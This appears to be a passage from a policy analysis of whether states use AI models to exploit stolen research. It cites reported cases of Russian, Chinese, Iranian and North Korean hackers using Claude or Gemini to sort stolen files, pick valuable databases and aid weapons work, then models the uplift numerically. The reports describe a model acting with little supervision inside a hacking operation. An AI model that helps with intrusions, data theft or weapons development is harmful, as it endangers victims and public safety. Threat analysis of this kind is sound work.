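The best-documented case of a state using a model on stolen research involves Russia. Anthropic found that hackers had used its Claude models in attacks on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It linked the hackers to a group called Midnight Blizzard. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that this group is also known as APT29. In 2020, Britain accused APT29 of seeking vaccine research.

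According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days they had worked out the system's design, parts and suppliers, as well as the details of the company's unannounced product. They used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic did not specify how much of the vision system analysis Claude did, or whether the results reached a Russian drone maker. A list of parts and suppliers could help Russia disrupt the drone's production even if nobody copies the drone.

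A model seems most likely to help with sorting stolen files, because this is slow work and the Stasi needed a whole department for it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse 37,000 words of simulated social media posts, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. A model on an isolated server can also read every stolen file without the state having to show them to another person who might reveal the source.

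In a 2025 operation that Anthropic attributed to Chinese state-backed hackers, Claude picked out the most valuable databases and organized the stolen data with little supervision, Fortune (2025) reported. But a password database is easy to recognize as valuable. To pick out the one test report that explains why an engine keeps failing, a model would need information about the problem the engineers at home are trying to solve.

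The evidence on Iran and North Korea is thinner. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers from both countries used its Gemini models at every stage of their operations, including copying data out of victims' networks. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to translate local languages and regional phrases, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This was apparently to write convincing phishing emails, but the same ability would let engineers read a stolen manual. The most suggestive sign for North Korea is still the document-search feature that Genians found on the Kimsuky group's server.

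In other cases, people have used a model's analysis without any known stolen research. An Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces (Basu, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop software for missiles, armed drones and other conventional weapons, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Some weapons developers evidently consider Claude's advice useful.

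Models could also widen the gap between what a state steals and what it can use. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes how AI lets weaker attackers automate and expand their operations. If hackers steal ten times as many files but engineers can absorb only twice as many, most of the extra files will go unused.

### What the companies cannot see

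An AI company can see what people ask its own models, but not what an engineer asks an open-weight model on a private server, which is what a careful weapons program would use. It also cannot tell whether its models' advice worked in the workshop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, investigations of break-ins, and the group's own research, but the break-ins provide evidence about thieves and victims, not about the engineers who receive the files.

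The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic described its own as notable and novel, not typical, and Martin noted that it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Martin also found OpenAI's similar reports less detailed. A lack of reported cases from Iran or North Korea is therefore weak evidence that their engineers don't use models this way. Microsoft separately described the method the Russian hackers used to reach victims through hotel Wi-Fi, which supports Anthropic's account of the theft but doesn't show what happened to the drone files.

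### Does the shortage move somewhere else?

Anthropic's engineers argue that models can now do some military and intelligence work that previously required scarce, highly trained people. They also expect access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. How much a weak program gains from models depends on whether it is held back by a shortage of experts or of materials and equipment.

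The earlier example of a program with five stages can show how this works. The weak program has a stolen design, which gives it a 0.9 chance of success at the design stage, and a 0.2 chance at each of the other four: materials, components, assembly and testing. Suppose a model multiplies its chance at each of those four stages by the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, or by either end of that estimate's interval:

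| Effect of the model at each of the four stages | Overall success in one try | Average attempts if the program keeps trying |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.14% | 21.1 |
| 0.74 times | 0.04% | 28.1 |
| 1.42 times | 0.59% | 15.2 |
| 2.62 times | 6.8% | 8.7 |

At the middle estimate, the model saves 5.9 attempts, compared with 2.2 for the stolen design, so modest help at many stages can be worth more than excellent help at one. But the range of estimates is very wide, and results from beginners in a biology laboratory may not carry over to a weapons factory.

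The example also assumes that a model helps as much with obtaining materials as with the other stages. If sanctions keep the chance at that stage at 0.2, the program has only a 2.6% chance of succeeding in one try, even under the highest estimate. A program that keeps trying would need about 11.8 attempts on average, 5 of them to obtain materials. The laboratory trial could not measure this problem because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and picked their materials from a stocklist.

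A state program's scientists differ from the trial's participants in ways that could make a model either more or less useful to them. They already know the basics, so they should ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes, as Hong and colleagues suggest experts do, but they also have less to learn from it. They can work for years instead of eight weeks, which gives them time to recover from bad advice but also to solve the problem without a model, as the three young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. A model may mostly save such a program time.

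The trial used models from mid-2025, and by December 2026 anyone could download better ones. A more realistic test of what a weak state could gain would give experienced engineers newer models, an incomplete set of somebody else's documents and several months to build something from them.
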